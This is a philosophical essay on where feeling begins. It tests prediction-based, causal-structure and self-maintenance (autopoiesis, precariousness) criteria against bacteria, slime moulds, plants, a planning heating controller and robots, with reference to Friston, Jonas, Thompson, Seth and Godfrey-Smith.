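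Restricting the claim to systems that predict excludes the governor and the oil drop, but it is not enough to identify feeling. A computer that forecasts the weather uses a model to predict. The human body also anticipates without feeling, as when cortisol rises before a person wakes. A theorist who appeals to prediction therefore has to say which kind of prediction matters.

### Models of what could happen

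Friston argues that even if a virus and a vegan both infer, only the vegan, his example of a conscious being, has a model with "temporal thickness" or "counterfactual depth". This model represents what would happen after each of several possible actions, and the vegan selects the action with the least surprising expected outcome. A conscious system thus selects among futures that it simulates, whereas natural selection acts on actual organisms, which survive or die.

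Friston finds some support in medicine. People with a reduced level of consciousness respond only with reflexes, which deal with present circumstances. Researchers also often study minimally conscious patients by asking them to imagine an activity such as playing tennis. A patient who can do this is very probably conscious, but one who cannot might still feel pain, so the test does not show that consciousness requires a model of possible futures.

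Friston proposes a condition for consciousness and self-consciousness. He mentions that inference about the inside of the body may explain emotions and gut feelings, but his condition does not refer to them. As an account of feeling, it fits some cases badly. The paralysed volunteers in Banzett and colleagues' experiment felt severe air hunger, although they could do nothing to get more air. Friston could reply that they could still model actions they were unable to perform. But if the capacity to model actions is what matters, it cannot explain why a person feels some states and not others, because they also have that capacity while their blood calcium rises and falls unnoticed.

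In *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020) ask where cognition begins and compare three imaginary creatures based loosely on *E. coli*. The first expects to be surrounded by nutrients and looks for them by swimming and tumbling, much as real *E. coli* do. It compares only its two latest readings, with no record of where it has been and no expectation about what comes next, so a brief change in the signal can make it tumble out of a nutrient-rich area.

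The second creature has an internal clock. The liquid around it thickens on cold nights, so swimming takes more energy, and the creature comes to associate this extra effort with one phase of its daily cycle. It then saves its energy-intensive chemistry for the warmer hours. It keeps to this schedule even on an unusually cold morning, when waiting would be better. People get jet lag because their internal clocks similarly keep to the old schedule after they change time zones.

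The third creature can compare actions under different suppositions. If sunlight dries up the nutrients, for example, the creature can work out what tumbling would lead to in a sunny place and in a shady one, and judge which kind of place it is probably in. It can also act just to find out which kind it is in. In technical terms, it calculates the expected free energy of each plan, which the first two creatures cannot do.

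Corcoran and colleagues place the start of cognition between the second creature and the third, but they do not rule out bacteria or plants in advance. They would count *E. coli* as cognitive if experiments showed that it seeks out information to plan where to swim, but not if a simpler process explained its behaviour. A horse, for example, grows its winter coat in response to shortening days without any strategy.

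Their proposal is about cognition, and they point out that perception in their sense need not involve conscious experience. Anyone who used it as a theory of feeling would have to argue that only creatures that compare possibilities can feel. That is far from obvious, because the apparent emotions of children born with almost no cerebral cortex are better evidence that they feel than that they plan.

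### Anticipation without neurons

If prediction of any kind were enough, many organisms without neurons would qualify. According to *Biological Prescience*, a review of anticipation in living things, preparing in advance is most useful when an organism is slow to respond and its environment is uncertain.

*E. coli* goes through a predictable sequence of changes when a mammal swallows it. According to *The cognitive cell*, the bacteria warm to 37 °C as they enter the mouth, then lose almost all their oxygen as they reach the gut. Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008), in *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, found that the bacteria use the first change to prepare for the second. Warmth alone switches on genes for life without oxygen, even when oxygen is plentiful.

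A later study, *A Shift to Human Body Temperature (37°C) Rapidly Reprograms Multiple Adaptive Responses*, found that warming *E. coli* to body temperature changes the activity of about 8 per cent of its genes. Within an hour, the bacteria turn down genes for using oxygen and turn up genes that protect them from acid. After four hours, many genes have moved back towards activity levels that suit the bacteria's actual surroundings. The predictive response therefore lasts a few hours, and the cell then relies mainly on responses to present conditions.

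*Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff* describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly warmed *E. coli* while keeping oxygen high. Over many generations, natural selection removed the link between the bacteria's responses to warming and to low oxygen, because warming no longer predicted a drop in oxygen.

Anticipation of this kind may also be less common than the example suggests. *Indirect and suboptimal control of gene expression is widespread in bacteria* looked for it in another species, *Shewanella oneidensis*, across 203 pairs of growing conditions and found only two possible cases. In the clearer one, the bacterium probably just fails to distinguish amino acids from the short chains of them in gelatin. The evidence for *E. coli* is stronger. *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia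 coli* (Rai, Kim and Tagkopoulos, 2022) studied seven carbon sources, such as sugars, that the bacterium encounters in different parts of the intestine. In 67 per cent of cases, gene activity was as expected if the bacterium anticipates.

Slime moulds can pick up a new pattern within their own lifetime. In *Amoebae Anticipate Periodic Events* (2008), Saigusa, Tero and colleagues exposed *Physarum* to three spells of unfavourable conditions at regular intervals, and it slowed down each time. They then kept conditions favourable, but it still slowed down when the next spell was due. According to *A mathematical model for period-memorizing behavior in Physarum plasmodium* (2009), the spells were cold and dry and came every 30 to 90 minutes.

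According to BioEd Online, the researchers explain this by proposing that the slime mould contains many chemical oscillators that run at different speeds. If the spells come every 60 minutes, oscillators with a cycle of about 60 minutes fall into step with them. An hour after the last spell, these oscillators reach the same point together, which slows the slime mould down. Those with cycles of 40 or 80 minutes are out of step by then. The rhythm soon fades, but a single later spell can revive it.

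Plants make a more precise forecast. Thale cress, *Arabidopsis thaliana*, stores starch by day and lives on it at night. It would starve before dawn if it used the starch too quickly, and grow less than it could if it used it too slowly. In 2013, Antonio Scialdone and colleagues argued that the plant sets the rate of use by dividing its remaining starch by the time until dawn.

Suppose a leaf has 96 units of starch at dusk, with 12 hours of darkness ahead. The rate of starch use is 96 ÷ 12, or 8 units an hour. After four hours there are 64 units and eight hours left, so the rate is still 8. Now suppose an experimenter turns off the lights four hours early, when the leaf has made only 64 units and dawn is 16 hours away. The rate should be 64 ÷ 16, or 4 units an hour. Real plants slow down this way on the first early night and use nearly all their starch by the expected dawn.

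Scialdone and colleagues showed that two substances could do the division. The amount of one, S, follows the amount of starch, and the amount of the other, T, follows the hours left until dawn by the plant's internal clock. If S produces an activator of starch breakdown and T destroys it, the activator settles at a level proportional to S ÷ T, where production equals destruction. The plant relies on its clock even when the clock is wrong, so thale cress kept on 28-hour days runs out of starch about 24 hours after the previous dawn.

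All three organisms anticipate, but there is no evidence that any of them compares possible actions. Warmth leads the bacterium to make one set of changes, the end of an interval leads the slime mould to slow down, and the plant's starch and clock together set one rate of starch use. Each forecast leads to one response, and none of the organisms has to represent what would happen if it responded differently. The bacterium's forecast is a product of evolution, while the slime mould acquires its own, but this difference doesn't affect how they use it.

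Like the creature with a clock, all three fail to meet the condition that Corcoran and colleagues set. Requiring a system to compare actions excludes bacteria and plants, as most critics want, without mentioning neurons. But proponents of this requirement still need to give a reason to connect comparing actions with feeling.

### Does action serve prediction?

One possible reason is that minimising surprise is the basic purpose of everything an organism does. Feeling would then be a late and sophisticated means to that end. Godfrey-Smith rejects the premise. He agrees that perception in complex animals may work by prediction, but thinks action is for getting things done, whether or not the results are surprising.

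Godfrey-Smith develops an old objection to the free energy principle, that an animal could best avoid surprise by staying in a dark room. The usual reply is that the animal would get hungry, and Corcoran and colleagues point out that the room would then no longer match its expectations. Godfrey-Smith's example of a male funnel-web spider is harder to answer. The spider spends most of his life in a den, where he ambushes passing prey, so he does not go hungry. But no female will come to him, so he has to leave and face the uncertainties outside to mate. Staying one more day always reduces surprise, but if he never leaves, he has no offspring.

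In reply to the dark-room objection, Seth has argued that organisms must let some things change in order to keep others the same. Godfrey-Smith answers that reproduction does not keep anything the same, and that the male spider in its den, for example, has no homeostatic problem.

Corals are another example. They release their eggs and sperm into the sea all at once, in response to cues from their surroundings. A coral's eggs and sperm meet those of its neighbours if it gets the timing right, and are wasted otherwise. The coral never receives any sign of the outcome, so better timing does not make its later sensory input any less surprising.

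Defenders could say that the population registers the result, since genes for good timing spread. Godfrey-Smith objects that "prediction" is then only a metaphor and that the theory no longer constrains what an individual does. Defenders could also say that the spider's model assigns a high probability to mating, so another day at home would be surprising. Active inference does treat preferences as expectations. But a theorist could then explain any behaviour by choosing suitable expectations, just as Baltieri and colleagues could fit a prediction to the governor by choosing ψ₀.

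The spider is also a problem for homeostatic theories that do not mention prediction. If only what keeps an animal's body within limits is good for it, leaving the den is bad for the spider. Animals presumably have feelings connected with mating and caring for their young, and those feelings can lead them to risk their own survival. A homeostatic theorist can say that such feelings evolved from simpler ones that served survival, but then not every feeling consists in regulating the animal's own condition.

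Godfrey-Smith's argument removes one theoretical reason for thinking that an animal must compare possible actions in order to feel, but it does not show that an animal could feel without doing so.

### A heating controller that plans

Comparing possible actions is easy to build into a machine. Suppose a room is at its target of 20 °C and normally loses 1 °C an hour. A storm is forecast to raise the loss to 5 °C in the second hour. The heating adds 3 °C an hour. A controller simulates four plans for the next two hours and scores each by squaring the temperature error at the end of each hour and adding the two squares.

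| Heating in the first and second hour | Temperature after 1 hour | Temperature after 2 hours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off, off | 19 °C | 14 °C | 37 |
| Off, on | 19 °C | 17 °C | 10 |
| On, off | 22 °C | 17 °C | 13 |
| On, on | 22 °C | 20 °C | 4 |

The controller chooses the last plan and starts to heat a room that is already warm enough, whereas a thermostat would leave the heating off for now. If temperatures are modelled as normally distributed around the target, the surprise of each temperature is proportional to its squared error, apart from a constant. The controller therefore selects the plan with the least surprising outcome, as Friston's condition requires.

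The program can also act to gain information. If it cannot tell whether someone has left a window open, it can run the heating for five minutes, see how fast the room warms, and then choose a plan. The same program could instead run inside a sealed box and keep its own circuit from overheating, by simulating several futures for its own condition and choosing among them. Unlike the bacterium, it indisputably has a model, because an engineer can point to the lines of code that implement it.

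Few people would believe that this controller feels anything, so a defender of the restriction has to say what it lacks. Deane (2021), in *Consciousness in active inference*, denies that choosing actions by their expected free energy is enough for experience. Deane holds that a conscious system must also estimate how reliably its actions bring about the outcomes it needs, over short and long periods. Deane calls this "subjective valuation" and connects it with affect, so the proposal is more relevant to feeling than Friston's or Corcoran and colleagues'. On this view, an animal's affective state reflects how much control it has.

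This is a plausible account of some moods, but a controller could satisfy a simple version of it. The controller could compare each prediction with what happened, keep average errors for the past hour, month and year, and rely on cautious plans when the averages rise. Deane has a richer hierarchy in mind, in which the estimates shape perception as well as action. Without a threshold for how rich the hierarchy must be, the account does not clearly exclude the controller.

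### Wiese's condition on causal structure

Wiese looks for a difference in hardware between living organisms and computers. He assumes that the right computations are sufficient for consciousness in living organisms, but leaves open whether they are in machines. A computer might only simulate consciousness, just as simulating a storm makes nothing wet. Wiese identifies four features of conscious organisms that ordinary computers lack, and asks which of them a conscious machine would need.

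Wiese rejects two features of computation in organisms as requirements for consciousness. The first is that an organism's hardware constrains its computations closely, whereas a program can run on many computers. But consciousness may have evolved several times in very different bodies, in which case any constraint from the body must be very general, and ordinary computers have constraints too. The second is that organisms compute with little energy. This is an advantage in evolution, but there is no obvious reason why consciousness should need it. A third feature is that an organism's computations help to keep it in existence. Wiese considers this a possible requirement, but perhaps too strong.

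That leaves what he calls causal flow. In an organism, the states that carry information about the outside world interact directly with the states at its boundary, and some of those boundary states interact directly with the world. Most computers have a von Neumann architecture, which separates the memory from the processor. In the planning controller, one part of the memory might hold the estimated temperature and another the latest sensor reading. Neither acts directly on the other. The processor fetches both numbers, calculates a new estimate and writes it back, so the hardware doesn't have the causal structure that the program describes.

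Wiese gives a reason to think this matters. A surgeon could in principle remove a brain, whether biological or made of silicon chips, and connect it to another body without changing its internal structure. If an ordinary computer simulates both an agent and its surroundings, no part of the hardware is the agent, so nobody could remove it and give it a body. Copying the program into a robot would leave the original hardware behind. Wiese also argues that whether a simulated storm counts as a storm may depend on whether one is inside the simulation, but that whether something is conscious should not depend on anyone's perspective.

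He admits that he has no decisive argument and calls causal flow only a plausible candidate for a necessary condition. The argument from removal is more convincing for a simulated agent than for the planning controller. The controller receives readings from real sensors and operates a real heater, and an engineer can unplug it from one box and connect it to another. It still fails the causal flow condition, because its numbers affect one another only through the processor. But it is hard to see why this indirect interaction should prevent feeling when the controller as a whole interacts directly with the world.

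The condition also does not exclude machines just for being simple. The steam governor has the direct causal connections that the controller lacks, since its arms act directly on the valve, but it has no model of possible futures. An engineer could add such connections to the controller, which does have a model, by building it from analogue circuits in which voltages stand for temperatures and act on one another directly. Wiese accepts that computers without a separate memory and processor might meet his condition. The analogue controller could compare the same four plans, and it would seem no more likely to feel than the digital version.

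### The verdict on machines

The implications for machines depend on the kind of prediction a theory requires and whether prediction is meant to be sufficient for consciousness. In a 2018 essay, Friston came close to treating it as sufficient, describing consciousness as nothing more than inference about one's own future. On that view, the planning controller would be conscious. In 2021, Wiese and Friston were more cautious. They treated the computations associated with consciousness as necessary conditions and denied that every computer that performs them is conscious.

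The table applies each condition to feeling, although most of the conditions were proposed for something else. The first four rows treat the condition as necessary and sufficient, and the last treats it as only necessary, as Wiese does.

| Feeling requires | Bacteria, slime moulds and plants | Steam governor | Planning controller on an ordinary computer | Planning controller in analogue circuits |
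|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaving as if minimising free energy | Feel | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted |
| A forecast of any kind | Feel | Excluded | Admitted | Admitted |
| Comparing the predicted results of actions | Do not feel, on present evidence | Excluded | Admitted | Admitted |
| The same, and estimating its own control | Do not feel, on present evidence | Excluded | Admitted if it tracks its errors and a simple version is enough | Admitted on the same terms |
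| Comparing actions, with Wiese's causal flow | Do not feel, on present evidence | Excluded | Excluded | Undecided |

Of these conditions, comparing actions best separates animals from bacteria and plants, but a heating controller that compares four plans also meets it. Also requiring causal flow excludes that controller and Solms and colleagues' agent, both of which score their plans by expected free energy on an ordinary computer. Together, the two conditions also exclude the self-maintaining robot if it runs on such a computer or only reacts to its sensors. If the robot compared plans using analogue circuits, the restriction would leave open whether it feels.

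## Restricting the claim to systems whose existence is at stake

An organism regulates the conditions of its own existence, so a cat that stopped regulating itself would die. A thermostat regulates a room and still exists if it stops working, and an engineer could switch off the planning controller for a year and restart it undamaged. Enactivists and some biological naturalists think this difference matters more than how many needs a system ranks or how far ahead it plans.

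### Jonas against the cyberneticians

In 1943, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, three founders of cybernetics, proposed that behaviour is purposeful when negative feedback steers it towards a goal. By that definition, a torpedo that homes in on a ship has a purpose. Hans Jonas replied in a 1953 essay that they had confused having a purpose with serving one. The torpedo serves the purpose of the people who launched it and has nothing to lose by missing, whereas an animal chasing prey has a purpose of its own because it needs to eat.

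Jonas traced this need to metabolism. A feedback machine exists whether or not it is running, but an organism "has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence", as Jonas put it in a line that Seth quotes. Jonas compared an organism, whose material is always changing, to the crest of a wave, which keeps its form as the water moves through it.

Jonas's claim that organisms must metabolize continuously to exist is too strong if taken literally. Bacterial spores, dry seeds and frozen human embryos can survive for years with almost no metabolism. Jonas could restrict the claim to active organisms, which would fit the common view that frozen embryos feel nothing. But since some organisms can also stop and restart, a machine's ability to do so would not be enough to rule out feeling in it.

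In *Projection or encounter?*, Hverven and Netland (2021) reconstruct Jonas's case that organisms really have purposes. Scientists leave purposes out of their explanations as a matter of method, but this doesn't show that purposes don't exist. Anyone who argues that they don't exist contradicts themselves, since arguing is purposeful. And if humans evolved from other organisms, it is implausible that only humans have purposes. These arguments support attributing purposes to people and probably to many animals, but they don't show where purposes begin. Jonas held that they begin with metabolism.

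### Autopoiesis, adaptivity and precariousness

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described more exactly what organisms do. As Thompson explains, a system is autopoietic if its processes produce components that keep those processes going, and if the resulting network forms a unit distinct from its surroundings. Every process in the network enables another and depends on another, as a cell's reactions and membrane do. Maturana and Varela called this property operational closure.

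Maturana and Varela thought autopoiesis was necessary and sufficient for life. Later researchers objected that a tiny bubble could be autopoietic if its membrane catalysed the production of more membrane. Such a bubble has no metabolism inside it and does nothing about its surroundings.

Autopoiesis alone is all or nothing, since a system either holds together or does not. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, therefore added a further condition, adaptivity. Every living system has a viability boundary, a limit beyond which it falls apart. An adaptive system can distinguish conditions that bring it closer to this limit from conditions that take it further away, and it changes its state or behaviour accordingly. It can thus respond to being better or worse off while it is still intact.

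A process in a system is precarious if it would run down without the rest of the system, even in otherwise equivalent physical conditions. An enzyme in a test tube at the right temperature and acidity, for example, works only until it breaks down, because there is no cell to replace it. Enactivists call a system autonomous if it is both precarious and operationally closed. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) describe such developments as extensions of the original theory, and perhaps departures from it.

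A system can be in danger without being precarious. Suppose a thermostat's casing cracks at −10 °C, so that when it heats the room on a cold night, it protects itself as well as the pipes. A theorist who required only that a system regulate something its existence depends on would have to count this thermostat. But the thermostat is not precarious, because its parts do not depend on its activity. The bimetallic strip, for example, would last just as long in a drawer.

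A candle flame is a system whose existence is at stake. Its heat melts the wax, the wick draws the liquid up, more heat turns it to vapour, and the vapour burns and produces heat. The hot gas also rises and draws in fresh air. Each of these processes depends on another, and all of them stop when the flame goes out. A flame does not regulate itself, however. It may return to its usual size after a draught, much as a ball rolls back to the bottom of a bowl, but it does not respond to the risk of going out.

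Bacteria have all three properties. Thompson's example of adaptivity is chemotaxis, but *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals it cannot use as food. Its recovery from acid is a clearer example, because the cell restores a condition it needs to survive.

| System | Makes its own parts and boundary | Precarious | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room thermostat | No | No | No |
| Candle flame | Sustains its reactions, but has no membrane | Yes | No |
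| *E. coli* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Immune system | Renews its cells, but has no boundary of its own | Yes | Yes, on a broad reading |
| Simulated agent | No | No | Only in relation to numbers in memory |
| Self-maintaining robot | No, it uses parts from a factory | No | Yes |

The restriction thus removes the thermostat but keeps bacteria and plants.

### From survival to value

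A better reason for this restriction than excluding thermostats is that it offers an answer to the problem that an observer decides which states count as good for a regulator. A cold room is bad only because the householder wants it warm, but a cell with a torn membrane stops existing whatever anyone wants. Enactivists conclude that the cell sets its own standard of good and bad.

Maturana and Varela originally denied this, holding that value exists only for an observer. Varela changed his position after reading Jonas. *Living systems* compares the two approaches and asks whether living things differ enough from the rest of nature to justify describing them in terms of purpose and value. The question is hard because a flame goes out without air, just as a cell dies without food, but few people would say that going out is bad for the flame. Adaptivity gives enactivists a reason to treat the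 cell differently, because the cell responds differently to conditions that sustain it and conditions that threaten it. This is still an interpretation of the cell's chemistry, but it identifies a standard that does not vary with the observer.

### From value to feeling

Thompson sets out how an enactivist might argue that all organisms feel:

1. A system that is autonomous and adaptive responds to events as good or bad for it.
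2. Every living cell is such a system.
3. Responding in this way involves feeling attracted or repelled.

Therefore, every living cell is sentient.

Thompson accepts the first two premises but finds no adequate support for the third. The idea of responding to value doesn't include the idea of feeling it, and if biologists can explain what bacteria do without appealing to feeling, feeling doesn't help to explain it. Varela also hesitated, saying in a 1987 conversation with the Dalai Lama that an amoeba shows what it likes and dislikes and is sentient in that sense, but has no "consciousness of pain or pleasure".

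Immune systems and insect colonies are a further difficulty because they are plausibly autonomous systems, yet we do not think of them as sentient individuals. If all living things feel, it must be because of something more than autonomy and responding to value.

The restriction also fails to separate felt from unfelt regulation in people. A severe fall in blood calcium can be fatal, as can a lack of oxygen. The person may notice cramps or tingling, but has no feeling of needing calcium comparable to air hunger. Thompson warns against drawing conclusions about bacteria from such comparisons. People's unconscious adjustments of posture, for example, may depend on their being conscious creatures, so they do not show that a bacterium's movements are unconscious. The warning is fair, but the calcium example still shows that a threat to an organism's existence is not enough to make the organism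 feel it. It leaves open whether bacteria feel anything.

Thompson also describes a different kind of argument for feeling in all organisms, based on Jonas's principle that "life can be known only by life". On this view, someone who knew only physics and chemistry would see molecules and never recognise a unified, purposeful being. We recognise living things because we know from our own case what being alive is like, and that includes feeling. Thompson thinks philosophers who reject scientific naturalism can use this argument, but says it can't be used to answer scientific questions such as whether a bacterium's sensing is pleasant or unpleasant. The argument also has a gap, because we may recognise another creature's need for food by remembering our own hunger and still be wrong about whether that creature feels hungry.

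### The case for animals only

In 2007, Thompson tentatively limited sentience to animals, which might seem safer if the argument for sentient cells is inconclusive. Thompson no longer finds the reasons for this limit compelling. One was that being conscious of something requires the ability to form intentions about it. Thompson now thinks this confuses having a feeling with recognising it as one's own. Another was that self-awareness needs a nervous system, but a swimming bacterium might sense its own movement as distinct from changes around it. Thompson also thought that consciousness in every cell would make it harder to explain how conscious and unconscious processes in the body relate. That worry concerns cells inside a larger organism and may not apply to cells that live alone.

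The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka make a more detailed case for animals. They propose an open-ended kind of associative learning as a marker of consciousness, and find it in most vertebrates, some arthropods and some cephalopods. Thompson points out that such learning is at best evidence that an animal is conscious, and that its absence is not evidence against consciousness in other organisms. Ginsburg and Jablonka also have to assume which abilities constitute consciousness. Thompson considers this circular, because researchers need a tested theory to determine which organisms feel, but need assumptions about which organisms feel to test the theory.

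Some of the remaining disagreement rests on impressions. According to Thompson, Godfrey-Smith finally rejected biopsychism in a 2020 book because what bacteria do does not seem to involve feeling. Thompson, who remembers the biologist Lynn Margulis showing films of microbes, has no difficulty seeing feeling in them. Neither impression is good evidence, so Premise 3 of the objection remains secure for thermostats but not for bacteria and plants.

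### Degrees of precariousness

A defender could suggest that precariousness comes in degrees and that feeling increases with it, but would then need a scale on which people and other animals score high and bacteria and flames score low.

Ranking systems by their risk of death gives the wrong order for how much they feel. In a bacterial population of constant size where every survivor divides in two, half the cells must die or be washed away before they divide. A healthy adult human is much safer. Even among people, an unconscious patient in intensive care is in far more danger than someone enjoying dinner, but feels less.

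Another possible scale is how quickly a system fails without supplies. *E. coli* can survive for days without food, whereas a person faints within about ten seconds if blood stops reaching the brain. This scale puts people above bacteria, but it puts a flame higher still, because a flame goes out even faster without air. It also ranks a shrew, which can starve within a day, above a crocodile, which can go for months without eating. Nothing else suggests that starving faster makes shrews feel more than crocodiles.

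Energy flow per gram is no better as a criterion. A candle gives off roughly 80 watts, about as much as a person at rest, but the burning gas in its flame weighs a few milligrams at most, so the flame has a far higher energy flow per gram than the person.

A more promising scale is the number of different threats a system can counter. A flame can't counter any, a bacterium can counter several, and a person can counter many more, for instance by storing food or putting on a coat. This matches the order most people expect. But the scale measures regulation rather than precariousness, and regulating more usually makes a system less precarious. It also gives controlling blood calcium the same weight as controlling breathing, and a robot with enough sensors and responses could score highly.

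A defender could multiply the measures of precariousness and regulation, so that a flame scores zero because it regulates nothing. With suitable weights, the product might rank people above bacteria. However, the defender would need a reason for choosing those weights other than that they give the expected result. Precariousness may be part of what makes some states good or bad for an organism, but on the scales considered here, how precarious an organism is does not indicate how much it feels.

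### Skin in the game

Seth uses self-maintenance as a reason to doubt that computers are conscious. Living systems have "skin in the game" because they constantly maintain themselves. Organisms and their cells produce themselves, unlike a car factory, which turns raw materials into cars, or a computer, which turns inputs into outputs.

An engineer can describe a computer's program without mentioning the upkeep of its chip. Seth argues that this separation may not be possible in brains. For example, neurons may fire spontaneously partly to prevent damaging chemicals from building up inside them. If so, the same electrical activity carries signals and helps keep the cell alive, and a chip that reproduced only the signals would omit the activity's role in keeping the cell alive.

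The example supports Seth's claim that function and material are hard to separate in a brain, but it does not show that the part left out matters to feeling. Liver cells also maintain themselves, and nobody thinks this gives the person feelings. To address this, Seth appeals to the free energy principle, which might connect the chemistry that keeps a cell alive with the predictions behind conscious experience. He acknowledges that researchers still dispute the connection, and that his case "is not watertight".

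Seth allows for life that is not based on carbon, so he concludes that conscious AI would have to be alive, not that it is impossible. Synthetic biologists have come closest to designing autopoietic systems, but so far they have modified existing cells rather than built them from scratch. Brain organoids, small clusters of neurons grown in a dish, are another borderline case. Their cells are alive, but the organoids typically have no body to regulate. Seth allows that consciousness might be a biological property without requiring a body. If so, a conscious organoid would support biological naturalism but count against theories that require bodily regulation.

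### Godfrey-Smith on metabolism

*Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (Godfrey-Smith, 2016) gives a more specific account of what computers lack. Metabolism takes place in water at the scale of nanometres, where water molecules hit each larger molecule trillions of times a second. A cell is therefore less like a set of gears than a system that biases random movements so that, on average, they have useful results. Even the simplest known cells involve hundreds of chemicals.

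Godfrey-Smith considers a cell that uses its senses to maintain this activity to be a subject in a minimal sense. A digital camera also senses and computes, but it does not control its own boundary or maintain a metabolism. He does not think being a minimal subject is enough for experience, which requires richer sensing and action. He suggests that experience plausibly increased gradually, at least from the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago. Animals developed complex eyes, limbs and ways of interacting during that period.

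This combination excludes bacteria and plants from the systems that feel, as most critics want. But bacteria and plants have metabolisms, so only the requirement for richer sensing and action excludes them, and the boundaries of that requirement are as unclear as those of Damasio's maps.

Metabolism matters more to Godfrey-Smith's view of machines. He accepts that a robot could really perceive, learn and remember, but only in a broad sense that ignores how it does so. Neurons change slightly each time they fire, and small molecules such as nitric oxide spread between neurons, blood vessels and other cells. Engineers design computers so that use alone doesn't change them.

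Godfrey-Smith uses these differences to answer Chalmers's thought experiment in which silicon chips replace a person's neurons. Chalmers assumes that the chips do exactly the same job. Godfrey-Smith replies that they could not, so the person's behaviour would also change, for example in its timing, and we need not conclude that the experience would stay the same. This weakens Chalmers's argument but does not show that the experience would fade. People's brains also differ from one another in fine detail, and people still feel. Godfrey-Smith concludes only that there is no reason to believe that a computer of a familiar kind could have experiences like ours. He leaves open whether engineers could create living activity.

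### What a biological naturalist has to show

In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel distinguishes two versions of biological naturalism. According to one, computers can never acquire some broad ability that consciousness requires. If frogs are conscious, for instance, its defenders must argue that no ordinary computer could match a frog in that ability.

In the other version, a computer could match the frog in every such ability and still lack consciousness because its low-level processes are different. Consciousness would then make no difference to how well a creature learns, plans or cooperates. Schwitzgebel thinks this is possible but places the burden of proof on its defenders. He adds that intelligent aliens have probably evolved with many different chemistries, and that it would be arbitrary to suppose only those like us are conscious. Seth avoids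 part of this objection by allowing for life without carbon.

Anyone who restricts feeling to precarious systems must likewise explain why precariousness matters. Suppose two robots behave identically, but one is made of steel and the other of a material that decays within a week unless the robot rebuilds it. On this view, only the second could feel. The second robot has the extra work of rebuilding itself, but the first could do the same work on parts that did not need it.

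### Kleiner's dilemma

In Kleiner's dilemma, biological naturalists must choose between properties that engineers may soon build into machines and whatever properties machines still lack. Engineers are already working on robots with bodies, for example, and on "mortal computation", in which a program depends on the particular hardware that learned it and is lost when that hardware fails.

Precariousness escapes the charge of being chosen merely because machines lack it, since Jonas had an independent reason to appeal to self-maintenance. He wanted to explain how an organism can have purposes of its own. The other side of the dilemma still applies, because the definitions of autopoiesis, adaptivity and precariousness don't rule out an engineered system that has all three. Engineers usually have little reason to build a machine that falls apart when switched off, though Kleiner suggests that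 self-maintenance might be useful in AI. The possibility of such a system is a problem only for theorists who want to exclude machines permanently. Seth can accept it because he already allows for living AI.

Kleiner proposes a reply to the objection that does not mention life. A formal description is a mathematical account of how a system is organised, such as a computer program. In Kleiner's definition, biological naturalism is true if no single kind of formal description captures what makes organisms capable of pain and determines when they are in pain. Building a machine seems to require a formal description, so Kleiner infers that no machine would be conscious in virtue of what it is.

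Biological naturalism, as Kleiner defines it, does not rule out machines that feel pain. One description might suffice for pain in an octopus and another for pain in a person, with nothing relevant in common. Biological naturalism would then be true by his definition, yet a machine built to either description could feel pain. The definition also omits self-maintenance, so it loses the explanation of value that made the restriction attractive.

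### The simulated agent and the robot

When the simulated agent "dies", the run ends but the computer is unharmed. Seth distinguishes simulating something from realising it, and a number that represents starvation only simulates it.

An engineer could make the death real by adding a fuse that destroys the computer when the energy variable reaches zero. The computer's existence would then depend on how well the agent finds food, but the agent would still not be precarious. Its activity does not maintain the computer, which would be safer with the program off. The engineer could just as easily have connected the fuse to a random number. Giving a machine a soft, easily damaged body, as Man and Damasio proposed, also makes it vulnerable but not precarious.

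A programmer could also simulate precariousness itself. Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published a computer model of autopoiesis in 1974, in which simulated particles form a membrane that decays and repairs itself. Someone who thinks only organisation matters might say this model meets the condition. On Jonas's and Seth's views, it does not, because no part of the computer deteriorates when the simulated membrane breaks.

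The self-maintaining robot has more at stake than the agent. It regulates itself, but it is not precarious, because its parts last for years without its activity, and it is not autopoietic, because it does not make those parts.

An engineer could change this by building the robot from soft materials that break down within a day. The robot would have to collect raw materials, turn them into new parts and an outer skin, and look for more before it fell apart. It would then be autopoietic, adaptive and precarious. Seth might count it as alive. Godfrey-Smith would want to know whether its chemistry resembled living activity in finer detail.

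*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), which Seth co-wrote, treats the organisation of an organism as one of five levels that might matter to consciousness, and treats requirements about material as a separate constraint. The modified robot could therefore meet a requirement about organisation but fail one about material. The report's illustrative estimates for current language models range from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending partly on which level is assumed to be critical.

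The table treats each condition as necessary for feeling but not sufficient. The last row is stricter than Godfrey-Smith's position, since he does not rule out all experience in systems without a metabolism.

| Feeling requires | Bacteria and plants | Candle flame | Simulated agent | Self-maintaining robot | Robot that rebuilds its decaying body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulating something its existence depends on | Undecided | Excluded | Excluded | Undecided | Undecided |
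| Operational closure and precariousness | Undecided | Undecided | Excluded | Excluded | Undecided |
| Autopoiesis, adaptivity and precariousness | Undecided | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Undecided |
| Life, whether or not based on carbon | Undecided | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Undecided if it is alive, otherwise excluded |
| Metabolism, with richer sensing and action | Probably do not feel | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Undecided if it has a metabolism and acts in rich enough ways |

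Requiring autopoiesis, adaptivity and precariousness gives a principled reason to exclude thermostats, flames and the machines in earlier sections, provided that all three properties are necessary for feeling. If they are necessary but not jointly sufficient, the requirement does not explain why people feel and bacteria may not. If they are also jointly sufficient, then bacteria, plants and the robot that rebuilds its decaying body all feel.

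## How a dividing line could be tested

Almost everyone agrees that people feel and that a bimetallic thermostat does not. People map their bodies, rank their needs, make predictions and maintain themselves, and the thermostat does none of these things, so both cases fit every proposed restriction and cannot help anyone choose among the restrictions. The restrictions differ on bacteria, worms and robots, but nobody knows whether these feel. A theorist who picks a restriction because its results for these cases seem plausible is only restating an opinion about them.

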